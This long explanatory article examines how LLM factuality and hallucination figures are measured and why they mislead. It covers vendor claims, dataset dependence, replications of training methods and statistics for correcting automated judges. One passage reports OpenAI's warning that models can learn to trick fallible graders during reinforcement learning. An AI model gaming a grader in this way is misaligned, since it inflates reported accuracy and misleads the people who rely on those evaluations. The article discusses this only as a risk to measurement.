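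Assuming no false alarms, missed errors could explain the whole difference between the two models only if the grader caught gpt-5-thinking's errors about a third as often as o3's. That seems unlikely, so gpt-5-thinking is probably more accurate on these prompts. The size of the improvement is less certain. If the grader caught 70% of o3's errors and 50% of gpt-5-thinking's, the true reduction in errors would be about 50% instead of 65%.

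OpenAI published the full instructions for its other test, in which o3 graded answers to the LongFact and FActScore prompts. Under these instructions, o3 lists each relevant claim once, in a sentence that makes sense on its own, runs up to three web searches per claim, and marks the claim as true, false or unsure. An outsider could run the same procedure on new answers, though search results change over time. If o3 favoured its own answers, the test would understate GPT-5's lead over o3.

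Error rates varied widely with the type of prompt. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, which covers seven models without web access, they ranged from 0.8% to 5.9% on LongFact's questions about concepts and from 3.7% to 37.7% on FActScore's biographies. With web access, none of the five models tested exceeded 5.7% on the biographies. A claim that a model makes few errors is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used and whether the model had web access.

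### Newer claims

Later announcements have emphasised relative reductions on difficult prompts. Signal and Syntax (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 5 May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. Those prompts covered medicine, law and finance, according to Peters in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction was 37.3%. These relative figures do not show how often the model is wrong, because a fall from 20% to 9.5% and a fall from 2% to 0.95% are both reductions of 52.5%.

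Testing models on conversations that users have flagged can also favour a newer model. Suppose two models each make errors on 20% of questions, but on different subjects. If the prompts come from conversations in which the older model made errors, it will do badly on them again, while the newer model may make errors on only about 20% of them. The test would then show a large improvement even though the models are equally accurate overall. How far this applies to GPT-5.5 Instant depends on which models produced the flagged answers.

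The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI built a set of challenging safety prompts around cases its existing models had not yet handled well, and that error rates on them don't represent average use. It also warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the scores with those in earlier cards.

The same caution seems to apply to factuality. According to the website Aigazine, the system card for GPT-5.2 gives GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of about 1.1% of claims on prompts that mirror real ChatGPT conversations, down from the 4.5% reported in August 2025. Yet the share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. If Aigazine copied the figures correctly, OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grader or the version of the model. Comparing the old 4.5% with the 0.8% that Aigazine gives for GPT-5.2 Thinking would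 suggest a fivefold improvement, but when the two models were measured together, the rate fell by only about a quarter, from 1.1% to 0.8%.

Even a model's name may not identify which version OpenAI tested. After the August 2026 update, OpenAI kept both the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use, in different products. Its claim of roughly 60% fewer factual errors concerns the August version, but anyone checking it through the coding tool Codex would have been testing the July version.

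Anthropic's published tests include short questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set called 100Q-Hard correctly, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 70.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a Google benchmark. Outsiders can repeat a test if its questions and reference answers are public, but these scores don't measure how accurate the model's long answers are.

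### Should readers accept private tests?

Developers have good reasons to test on their own data and to use automated graders. Real conversations show what people ask, whereas language models wrote many of the public prompts. Publishing those conversations would breach users' privacy, and private prompts are less likely to end up in the training data of other companies' models. An automated grader can check thousands of answers from every new version before release, and it may be more accurate than the people available to check it.

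A developer that tests its own model chooses the prompts, the grader and which results to publish, and it benefits commercially if the new model looks better. It can also make honest mistakes. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. When a test's prompts and answers are private, readers have to rely on the company to notice such a mistake.

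The grader may also resemble one used in training. In the same card that reports GPT-5's error rates, OpenAI warns that models can learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning, because doing so earns a high reward. OpenAI does not say there whether it used the factuality grader, or one like it, in training GPT-5. If it did, the grader could miss more errors in GPT-5's answers than in the older model's, and the improvement would look larger than it is.

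Outside tests of GPT-5 have had less striking results, though none of them repeats OpenAI's tests. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives results from Vectara, a company that runs a public hallucination leaderboard. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 1.4% and GPT-4o's was 1.49%, a relative reduction of 6%. Vectara measures "grounded" hallucination, in which a model departs from a source it has been given, so its result doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures for open questions.

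A test for the journal *Nature* came closer to measuring long-form factuality. Human Progress quotes Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who ran GPT-5 on ScholarQA-CS, a set of open-ended computer-science questions. With web access, GPT-5 scored 55% for correctness, compared with 54% for human experts and 57% for OpenScholar, a system from Asai's institute. GPT-5 did worse without web access. With it, GPT-5 did about as well as human experts on one kind of question, but the results include no score for o3, so they can't confirm or refute the reduction that OpenAI reported.

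## Why a result on one dataset may not hold on another

The outside tests of GPT-5 used different questions and evidence than OpenAI's tests did, and the improvement looked smaller. Both sets of results could be right, because every dataset fixes conditions that affect a model's score. People seldom mention these conditions when they quote a headline figure. The table lists five of them.

| Condition | FActScore biographies | Other datasets |
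|---|---|---|
| Topic | Lives of people | Users' own questions, research reports, misleading claims on social media |
| Rarity of the subject | An even spread over five levels of fame | Mostly little-known details in FACTORY |
| Length of the answers | 111 to 155 words on average | 465 words on average in FastFact-Sent |
| Models that wrote the answers | Three systems in use in early 2023 | AI research agents in DeepFact-Bench |
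| Evidence source | English Wikipedia | Google Search results, research papers |

The rarity of the subjects alone can change a score substantially. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% on the most famous people to 16% on the least famous, so its overall score of 58.3% depends on how Min and colleagues sampled the names. If ChatGPT answered every prompt, it would score about 67% on a test set with 80% of its names from the top level of fame and 20% from the bottom, and about 29% if those proportions were reversed.

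PerplexityAI's precision also fell by half as the subjects of the biographies became rarer, even though it could use a search engine. Earlier studies had found that rarity made little difference to models with retrieval on short questions, but this did not hold for biographies.

### General and local advantages

A simple equation helps to show what a single dataset can and cannot establish:

score = model effect + dataset effect + interaction + noise

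The model effect is a model's average score over all the datasets that matter to the reader. The dataset effect is how much easier or harder a dataset is than average, for all models alike. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model does on a particular dataset than those two effects predict. Noise is the variation between samples of prompts or between runs of the judge.

The dataset effect can be large even when the name of the dataset stays the same. Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact regenerated in 2026, and found that it shifted scores by about 19 points compared with the 2024 version, with identical model weights. If two models take the same test, this effect cancels out of the difference between them. The interaction does not cancel:

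lead of A over B = difference in model effects + difference in interactions + noise

Suppose model A scores 70% on biographies and model B scores 60%. The table shows two situations that would both produce this result.

| Situation | Model | Biographies | History questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General advantage | A | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| General advantage | B | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Local advantage | A | 70 | 70 | 70 |
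| Local advantage | B | 60 | 80 | 70 |

A's 10-point lead comes entirely from the model effects if its advantage is general, and entirely from the interaction between model and dataset if its advantage is local. We cannot tell which is the case from the biographies alone.

More biographies would not help distinguish the two situations, because A's lead on biographies would be the same in both. If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points from one person to the next, 100 biographies give a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15 points for A's lead. With 10,000 biographies, the interval shrinks to about 9.5 to 10.5 points, which is a very precise estimate, but only of the lead on biographies.

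Adding datasets does help. Let τ be the standard deviation of the lead from one dataset to another, σ its standard deviation from one prompt to another, D the number of datasets and n the number of prompts in each. The standard error of the estimated general lead is then

√(τ²/D + σ²/(D·n))

With τ = 8 and σ = 25, a test on 100 prompts from one dataset has a standard error of 8.4 points. Raising the number of prompts to 10,000 lowers it only to 8.0. Spreading the original 100 prompts over four datasets lowers it to 4.7. The formula assumes that the datasets are a random sample of the tasks the reader cares about, so the gain from using several datasets is smaller if they share material.

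### How rankings change between tasks

Song and colleagues gave 16 models 50 prompts from each of six tasks and scored the answers with VeriScore. The ELI5 task uses questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and AskHistorians uses history questions from another forum. For FreshBooks, the models continued passages from recent non-fiction books. ShareGPT uses prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. The table gives the average F1@K of four of the models, with K set separately for each task.

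| Model | Biographies | ShareGPT | LongFact | FreshBooks | ELI5 | AskHistorians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7 | 51.5 | 86.7 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37.1 | 44.7 | 79.4 | 49.5 | 58.7 | 43.5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 72.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 41.2 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 14.1 | 49.2 | 70.3 | 52.6 | 57.9 | 45.2 |

GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Haiku on every task, by 7 to 21 points, so its advantage over Haiku looks general. Haiku's advantage over Qwen1.5-1.8B, a very small model, is mostly specific to biographies. Haiku led by 23 points on biographies but by only 4 on average, and Qwen was ahead on three of the six tasks. By the equation above, about 19 of the 23 points are interaction or noise. Testing the two models only on biographies would greatly overestimate the general difference between them.

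Mistral-7B ranked eleventh of the 16 models on biographies and first on ShareGPT. Its 3-point lead over GPT-4o on ShareGPT could easily be chance, because the comparison used only 50 prompts. But Mistral-7B was 27 points behind GPT-4o on biographies, and chance is unlikely to explain a 30-point swing between the two datasets.

Song and colleagues also compared the ranking of models on each task with the ranking by average score. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way. Tau ranged from 0.56 for ShareGPT to 0.83 for biographies. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, so roughly 26 pairs are in a different order in the ShareGPT ranking than in the average ranking, and roughly 10 are in the biography ranking.

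They conclude that a thorough evaluation needs several tasks, because scores on one do not necessarily correlate well with scores on another. That is fair, but the rankings still agreed far better than chance, and all the correlations were statistically significant. GPT-4o came first on five of the six tasks, and Gemma-2B came last on five. One task was usually enough to identify the best and worst of these models, but it did not reliably rank models with similar averages.

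Some of the interaction may come from the judge. The claims that Song and colleagues sampled from ELI5 answers averaged 12 words, while those from FActScore biographies averaged 7. Longer claims are harder to confirm from search results. For example, VeriScore rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era because no search result mentioned both. A model that writes many claims like this could score lower on some tasks without being less accurate.

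The rankings of more recent models also change between datasets. When Jafari and colleagues scored six models automatically, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest precision on biographies (14.1%) and the lowest on LongFact (28.6%). GPT-4o mini was 0.8 points behind it on biographies but 10 points ahead on LongFact. Answer length may explain part of the reversal, because Gemini's LongFact answers contained about 60 claims each and GPT-4o mini's about 38. The evidence source also changed, from Wikipedia for the biographies to Google Search for LongFact, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

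Model rankings can also depend on the language of the prompts. Ning and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was the most factual model they tested on LongFact, which is in English, but Chinese models had a clear advantage on the team's Chinese prompt set.

An average over several datasets can still mislead a reader who has one use in mind. *CoEval* (2026) ranks six models in four domains, using a panel of language models to score general quality rather than factuality. Gemini Flash had the best average but ranked first only in legal analysis. GPT-4o mini was best for clinical reasoning and explaining code, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was best for mathematics.

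### Human verdicts on easy and hard prompts

The comparisons above between tasks rely on automated judges, so some of the variation could come from the judges' errors. The human verdicts that Chen and colleagues collected for FACTORY avoid this problem. All six models received 20 retrieved passages with each prompt.

| Prompts | Supported claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | about 90% | about 10% |
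| FactBench, hard part | about 85% | about 15% |
| FACTORY | about 75% | about 25% |
| FACTORY, hard part | about 60% | about 40% |

The models' error rate quadrupled from LongFact to the hard part of FACTORY. A developer could truthfully advertise any of them as about 90% or about 60% accurate, depending on the prompts. As elsewhere, some of the claims counted as errors are ones for which annotators found no evidence either way, and such claims may be more common when the subject is obscure.

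Chen and colleagues designed FACTORY to be difficult. They kept only questions on which Llama models had a precision below 60% according to VeriScore. For the hard part, they selected 421 prompts on which Claude and GPT models reached only about 50%. This put Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because they had to answer prompts that models from their own families had already done poorly on, while the selection did not depend on how Gemini, DeepSeek or Qwen performed. FACTORY is therefore better evidence of how far scores can fall than of which model is the most accurate.

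In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced each of 100 hard prompts with about two general questions, each asking for basic information on a name in the prompt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time without retrieved passages, were more accurate on the general questions than on the original prompts. The general questions were still harder for them than the prompts in older benchmarks. This suggests the original prompts are hard both because their subjects are rare and because they ask for specific details.

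### Five training methods, tested again

Claims that a training method improves factuality face the same problem, because the gain is measured between two versions of a model on particular datasets. Amatya and colleagues (October 2026) re-ran five such methods. No dataset or starting model was common to all five original papers. FactAlign's tests of factuality used LongFact and biographies, for example, while FAITH's used four sets of short questions. The measures differed too. Three resembled precision, one gave credit for refusals and one left refusals out. Readers therefore could not tell from the original papers which method worked best, or whether any of the gains would appear on another method's test.

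Amatya and colleagues began by repeating each method in its original setting, as far as they could with missing code and retired judges.

| Method | What the training favours | Published result | Result when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Long answers with high precision | +5.6 points of FActScore on biographies, compared with standard training | +2.6 |
| FactAlign | Answers and sentences that a judge rates as factual | +24.8 points of F1@100 on LongFact | −2.6 |
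| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with some credit for declining | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Long answers with many supported claims | +21.2 points of precision on biographies | +1.1 |
| FAITH | Short answers that reflect what the model is estimated to know | +1.2 points of precision on average over four question sets | +0.3 |

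The FAITH figures exclude a final retrieval stage that Amatya and colleagues could not run. The published gain with that stage was about 10 points.

KnowRL's accuracy gain reproduced, but it does not mean that the model knew more. Without KnowRL training, the model attempted about 449 of 500 questions and got nine right. The released KnowRL model attempted only 35 and got two right, so accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7% even though the number of correct answers fell.

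Amatya and colleagues also reproduced FLAME's factuality gain, at about half its published size. FLAME had also claimed that the training did not make answers less helpful. In the published comparison, a language model acting as judge preferred FLAME's answers to the standard model's 51.2% of the time. In the reproduction, the figure was 37.7%, though Amatya and colleagues had to use different reward models and a different judge.

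The retrained FactAlign model was worse than its starting model, whereas the version its developers released beat its own starting model by 2.7 points. The retraining omitted a set of general-purpose data, and the original paper reported no gain without them. The published improvement therefore seems to depend on the data as well as the training method.

### The common benchmark

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the results on the same four datasets. The biography prompts and Alpaca-Fact, a set of instructions that ask for facts, call for long answers, while SimpleQA and TruthfulQA consist of short questions. VeriScore judged the long answers and GPT-4o graded the short ones. The table gives percentages for three of the four datasets.

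| Model | Precision on biographies | Precision on Alpaca-Fact | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1 | 61.8 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 62.1 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 59.8 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 58.2 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 62.4 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 37.4 | 10.1 | 17.0 |

None of the increases in the table is statistically significant, and several scores fell sharply. On SimpleQA, the untrained model got 3.4% of the questions right and no method got more than 5.2%.

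FAITH's precision on biographies is the highest in its column, but its answers are too short to be useful. It was trained on quiz questions with answers of a few words, and its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims, while the untrained model's averaged 274 words. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, FAITH's lead in precision became statistically significant, even though its biographies were not an improvement. FAITH's developers had presented it as a general method for improving factuality, and their tests on short questions could not have revealed this problem.

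FactGRPO produced the only other significant gain. With irrelevant claims removed, its F1@20 on biographies was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. But K depends on which models are compared. When Amatya and colleagues added one more model, K rose from 20 to 23, and the gain was no longer significant.

Larger differences were more stable. Regrading the TruthfulQA answers with another language model changed up to a third of the labels, but the big losses by FactGRPO and FAITH remained.

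Results on the common benchmark do not show that the methods fail in general. Amatya and colleagues used one model with 8 billion parameters, trained only a small set of added weights, and ran each method once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. Most of their training budgets were smaller than the originals. FactGRPO had 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, so its result is weak evidence about full-length training. Their own audit also found that VeriScore rejects many true claims. A non-significant difference does not rule out a small real gain, and FLAME did show one when they applied it to a 70B model.

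The evidence against a general benefit is strongest for FAITH, because the failure is large and the short training answers explain it. For the others, the results mainly show that the published gains did not carry over to one reasonable new setting. Too many conditions changed at once to say why, including the model, the amount of training and the judge.

### Changing only the evidence

Amatya and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to isolating a single condition. They had the same model verify the same claims, extracted from the same biographies, against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. For the untrained model, it fell from 35% to 14%.

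Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while nearly everything Wikipedia supported also had support on the web. Since the answers had not changed, the drop means that many of the claims were not in the Wikipedia articles, or that the search within those articles failed to find them, rather than that the models had become less truthful.

The ranking also changed. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model when answers were checked with web search, but above it when the same answers were checked with Wikipedia. FactGRPO's lead with Wikipedia was statistically significant, so a paper that used only Wikipedia could have reported a significant improvement that did not appear with web search.

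For example, suppose one model writes ten claims about Orla Venning, and the encyclopedia and the web both support the same six. Another model draws on old newspaper stories, so the web supports seven of its ten claims but the encyclopedia supports only four. The second model then leads by 70% to 60% when the claims are checked with web search, but trails by 40% to 60% when they are checked against the encyclopedia.

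Changing the evidence source also changed the search method. For Wikipedia, the judge saw short passages from a 2023 copy, chosen by matching words in the claim, whereas the web evidence came from a commercial search engine. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how well each search worked. But evaluators choose the search method together with the evidence source, so their scores reflect both.

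### When one dataset is enough

Researchers have good reasons to work with a single dataset. If they change one thing about a model and keep the prompts, evidence and judge the same, any reliable difference in the scores must come from that change. This is enough to show that the effect exists somewhere, though not how widely it holds. One dataset can also refute a general claim, as the three-word biographies do for FAITH.

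A familiar task also makes mistakes easier to recognise. Min and colleagues define FActScore under three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions reasonably well, and because people vary widely in nationality, profession and fame. They state that the measure is unsuitable for nuanced or debatable facts. Adding contested historical questions would broaden the test but make its labels less reliable. Human labels also already exist for biographies, so researchers know something about how the judge goes wrong.

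These arguments justify running the study on one dataset, but not describing the result as if it covered others. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example of a controlled study that explicitly states its limits. Its goal was to let users request a level of precision, such as 90%, and get an answer that reaches it while keeping as much detail as possible.

To make the training data, they had Mistral-7B write biographies and used GPT-4 to divide them into claims. They asked Mistral-7B whether each claim was true and measured the probability it gave to "True". If a biography fell short of the requested precision, they removed the claims with the lowest probabilities until it reached that precision, and GPT-4 joined the remaining claims into a new text. They repeated this for different levels of precision and trained Mistral-7B on the results.

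The test covered 183 people who did not appear in the training data. FActScore's automated measure determined how many biographies reached the requested precision.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no target in the prompt | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Original, target in the prompt | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Trained, target in the prompt | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

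The comparison is well controlled because the model, the people and the measure are the same in each row. The middle row shows that adding the target to the prompt is not enough without training. The evidence is stronger for the strict targets than for the 80% target, where the improvement over the original model is only about five people. Even after training, most biographies missed the target the user requested.

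Gong and colleagues state in their limitations section that they tested only one mid-sized model, only on English biographies, and using only FActScore. But in the abstract they describe an improvement in "models'" ability to respect factuality requirements, without naming the task or the model. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the method works for language models in general.

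The method may not work equally well elsewhere. Gong and colleagues used FActScore both to build the training data and to test the result, so the model may have learned to score well on that measure in particular. Mistral-7B also ranked eleventh on biographies and first on ShareGPT in Song and colleagues' comparison. Training that improves it on one of its weaker tasks might help less on a task where it already does well.

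Gong and colleagues found that training Mistral-7B in this way raised the share of English biographies that reached a requested precision of 90% from 5.5% to 12.6%, as measured automatically against Wikipedia. They would need results on other kinds of question to extend this finding to long answers in general, and would need to repeat the training on other models to extend it to language models in general. To say that the training makes models more truthful, they would also need evidence that the gain holds when people check the claims in the answers against sources other than Wikipedia.

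## What a small set of human labels can establish

A human-labelled dataset can contain less information than its number of labels suggests. FActScore's annotators labelled about 5,500 of ChatGPT's claims, but these came from only about 157 biographies. Claims in the same biography tend to be right or wrong together. If the model confuses the subject with someone else, most of the biography will be wrong, and if the subject is famous, most of it will probably be right. Labelling another claim about the same person therefore adds less information than labelling a claim about a new person.

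### Why 5,500 claims may be worth only 700

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of claims per answer, and r is the correlation between claims in the same answer. If r is 0, claims from one answer are no more alike than claims from different answers. If r is 1, every answer is entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the total number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative.

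ChatGPT's biographies contain about 35 claims each (m). If the correlation between claims in the same biography (r) is 0.2, the design effect is 7.8, and the 5,500 claims give about as much information as 700 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on ChatGPT's score of 58.3% then grows from 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points.

The value of 0.2 is assumed but plausible. ChatGPT's precision falls from 80% to 16% across the five levels of fame, and that fall alone would produce an r of about 0.2 if the steps were even and each level contributed equally. Other differences between answers would raise r. ChatGPT's refusals would lower it if they mostly concerned obscure people, because the data would then include fewer of the worst biographies.

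Other evaluations give a similar range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares the naive standard error with the correct one, which allows for groups of related questions. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, which asks many questions about each text passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Given the sizes of the groups, these ratios imply that r is roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively.

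The table shows how much the choice of r matters for 157 answers with 35 claims each. The last column gives the smallest true difference between two similar models that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting, if each model had its own set of 157 answers.

| r | Equivalent independent claims | 95% margin | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,500 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 0.1 | 1,250 | 2.7 points | 5.5 points |
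| 0.2 | 700 | 3.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 0.4 | 380 | 5.0 points | 10.1 points |

Researchers who have the labels don't need to assume a value for r. Miller's formula estimates the effect of clustering from whether scores in the same group tend to fall on the same side of the average. A simpler method is to calculate the precision of each answer and treat those 157 numbers as the data. This suits FActScore, which is an average over answers.

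Many published error bars probably don't account for the problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Label more answers, with fewer claims from each

An answer is worth at most 1/r independent claims, however long it is. With r at 0.2 the limit is five, and a biography with 35 labelled claims is already worth 4.5. If annotators labelled only ten randomly chosen claims in each of the 157 biographies, they would judge less than a third as many claims, and the margin of error would grow only from 3.6 to 4.1 points. Costs would fall by less, because an annotator has to read up on each person before judging the first claim.

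Comparing datasets by their number of claims can therefore be misleading. Niwa and colleagues' Japanese dataset has 1,952 claims from 170 answers. At the same r, those would be equivalent to about 630 independent claims, nearly as many as ChatGPT's 5,500 claims would be. DeepFact-Bench's 944 sentences come from 20 reports and would be equivalent to about 90. The same reasoning applies when researchers use the labels to measure a judge's accuracy, because a judge that retrieves the wrong page for one person can misjudge most of that person's biography.

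Labelling a second answer to the same prompt is also less useful than labelling an answer to a new prompt, though it costs about the same. In an example by Miller, with right-or-wrong scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, sampling two answers per question lowers the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it.

### Which differences between models are detectable

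The gaps between successive systems in the FActScore study were 16 and 13 points, well above the 7.4 points in the table, so the labels were good enough to rank those three systems. Two models that differ by 2 or 3 points would be too close to separate with these labels.

Giving both models the same prompts helps, because both will usually do better on famous people than on obscure ones. Miller recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt and calculating the standard error from those differences. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the detectable difference falls from 7.4 to 5.2 points with the same number of prompts.

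Detecting a 2-point difference would still take about 1,060 biographies from each model. Labelling both sets would cost about $8,500 at the FActScore price of $4 per biography, and over $180,000 at Niwa and colleagues' price of $86.

Accuracy varies less from answer to answer in more accurate models, so the same absolute difference is easier to detect. For two models with a precision of about 95%, roughly 210 answers each would be enough to detect a 2-point difference. But a 2-point gain would remove a large share of the remaining errors, cutting the error rate from 5% to 3%. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 830 answers from each model.

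*evalci* (2026) describes a software library that performs such calculations before a study starts. The library also corrects for making many comparisons. Ten models form 45 pairs, so a researcher who tested every pair at the usual 5% level would expect about two "significant" differences by chance, even if all ten models were equally accurate.

### Correcting a judge from its error rates

Scoring more answers with an automated judge reduces random error but not the judge's bias. A small set of human labels can correct for that bias.

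One correction reverses the earlier equation for a judge's reported precision, q = b + (a − b)p, where a and b are the shares of true and false claims that the judge accepts. Solving for the true precision p gives

p = (q − b)/(a − b)

If the judge accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, a reported precision of 84% corresponds to a true precision of (0.84 − 0.30)/0.60, or 90%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in those two acceptance rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the same equation holds when a judge chooses the better of two answers.

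The correction removes the bias but adds random error, because dividing by a − b magnifies any mistake in the estimated rates. Suppose people have labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims to estimate a and b, and the judge has scored an unlimited number of others. If the claims are independent, the corrected estimate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. If people had instead labelled 200 random claims by the model and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 4 points.

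Lee and colleagues show how to divide the labels between supported and unsupported claims to shorten the interval. In this example, their rule would assign about 150 labels to supported claims and 50 to unsupported ones, because the judge accepts most claims and the rate at which it accepts supported ones matters most. The margin falls to about 7.5 points, which is still wider than the margin from human labels alone.

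They also worked out when the corrected judge is the better choice. A judge that is equally accurate on true and false items must be right at least 85% of the time to help at all. At 90% accuracy, it helps only when the true score is between about 17% and 83%, and at 95%, only when the true score is between about 6% and 94%. A judge therefore needs to be extremely accurate to help measure a model that seldom makes mistakes.

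Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of trials but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. None of the seven judges tested on this task met the condition for improving on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1 mini met it. Both tests measure preference, so they don't show how well judges of factuality would do.

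### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct approach, which doesn't require the judge's error rates. A judge scores a large number of answers, and people score a small random sample of answers that the judge has scored too. The estimate is

estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled answers

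If the judge gives the large set an average precision of 70%, and people score the labelled answers 4 points higher than the judge does, the estimate is 74%. The judge's errors on individual answers can be of any kind, because the labelled sample measures their average effect.

The standard error of the estimate is

√(s_d²/n + s_j²/N)

where n is the number of labelled answers, N the number in the large set, s_d the standard deviation of the human-minus-judge difference, and s_j the standard deviation of the judge's scores. Suppose N is 5,000 and n is 200. The standard deviations are 0.25 for the human scores, 0.20 for the judge's scores and 0.18 for the difference.

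| Method | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human-labelled answers alone | 1.77 points | 3.5 points |
| 5,000 judged answers alone | 0.28 points | 0.6 points, plus an unknown bias |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.30 points | 2.6 points |

Without the judge, people would have to label about 370 answers to get the same precision. Using the judge avoids labelling 170 of them, which would cost about 700 dollars at the FActScore price and 14,600 dollars at Niwa and colleagues' price.

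Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled answers. If the judge scored a million answers instead of 5,000, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 385 human-labelled answers, instead of 370.

This calculation treats each whole answer as one unit, so the clustering of claims within answers is not a problem. Using whole answers also lets the calculation correct for mistakes in claim extraction, provided the annotators make their own list of claims. If they label only the claims that the judge extracted, the calculation corrects for errors in the judge's verdicts but not for claims the judge missed or distorted.

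A poor judge can make the estimate worse than one from human labels alone if the differences between its scores and the human scores vary more than the human scores do. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by weighting the judge according to how well its scores track the human ones. With a weight of 0 the method ignores the judge, and with a weight of 1 it is the original version. In the worked case the best weight is about 0.84, which makes the estimate about as precise as one from 380 human-labelled answers.

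### How many labels a judge can save

The possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's scores and the human ones. With the best weight and unlimited judged answers, each human label does the work of at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels. In the worked case ρ is 0.70, so the limit is 1.97.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that for right-or-wrong scores no unbiased method can do better than this formula, and that the limit is at most 2 whenever the judge's scores are correct no more often than the tested model's answers. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it scores.

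High agreement with the truth is not enough to make a judge useful. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A judge that accepts all 100 answers agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but it gives no information about which answers are wrong, so it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed. Another judge rejects the ten wrong answers and also ten right ones. It also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but with its help each human label can be as informative as up to 1.8 labels without the judge.

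The proof assumes that each item is simply right or wrong, that the labelled items are a random sample, that the method is unbiased however the judge behaves, and that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit of 2 to judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but they prove this extension only for prediction-powered inference. If such a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit doubles to 4.

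Long answers fit these conditions only partly. A single claim is either supported or not, but claims in the same answer are not independent. A whole answer has a fractional score, which the proof does not cover. The formula 1/(1 − ρ²) still gives the most that prediction-powered inference can achieve. A judge with web access could also be more accurate than the model, because checking a claim online may be easier than writing one from memory. The limit of 2 would not apply to such a judge.

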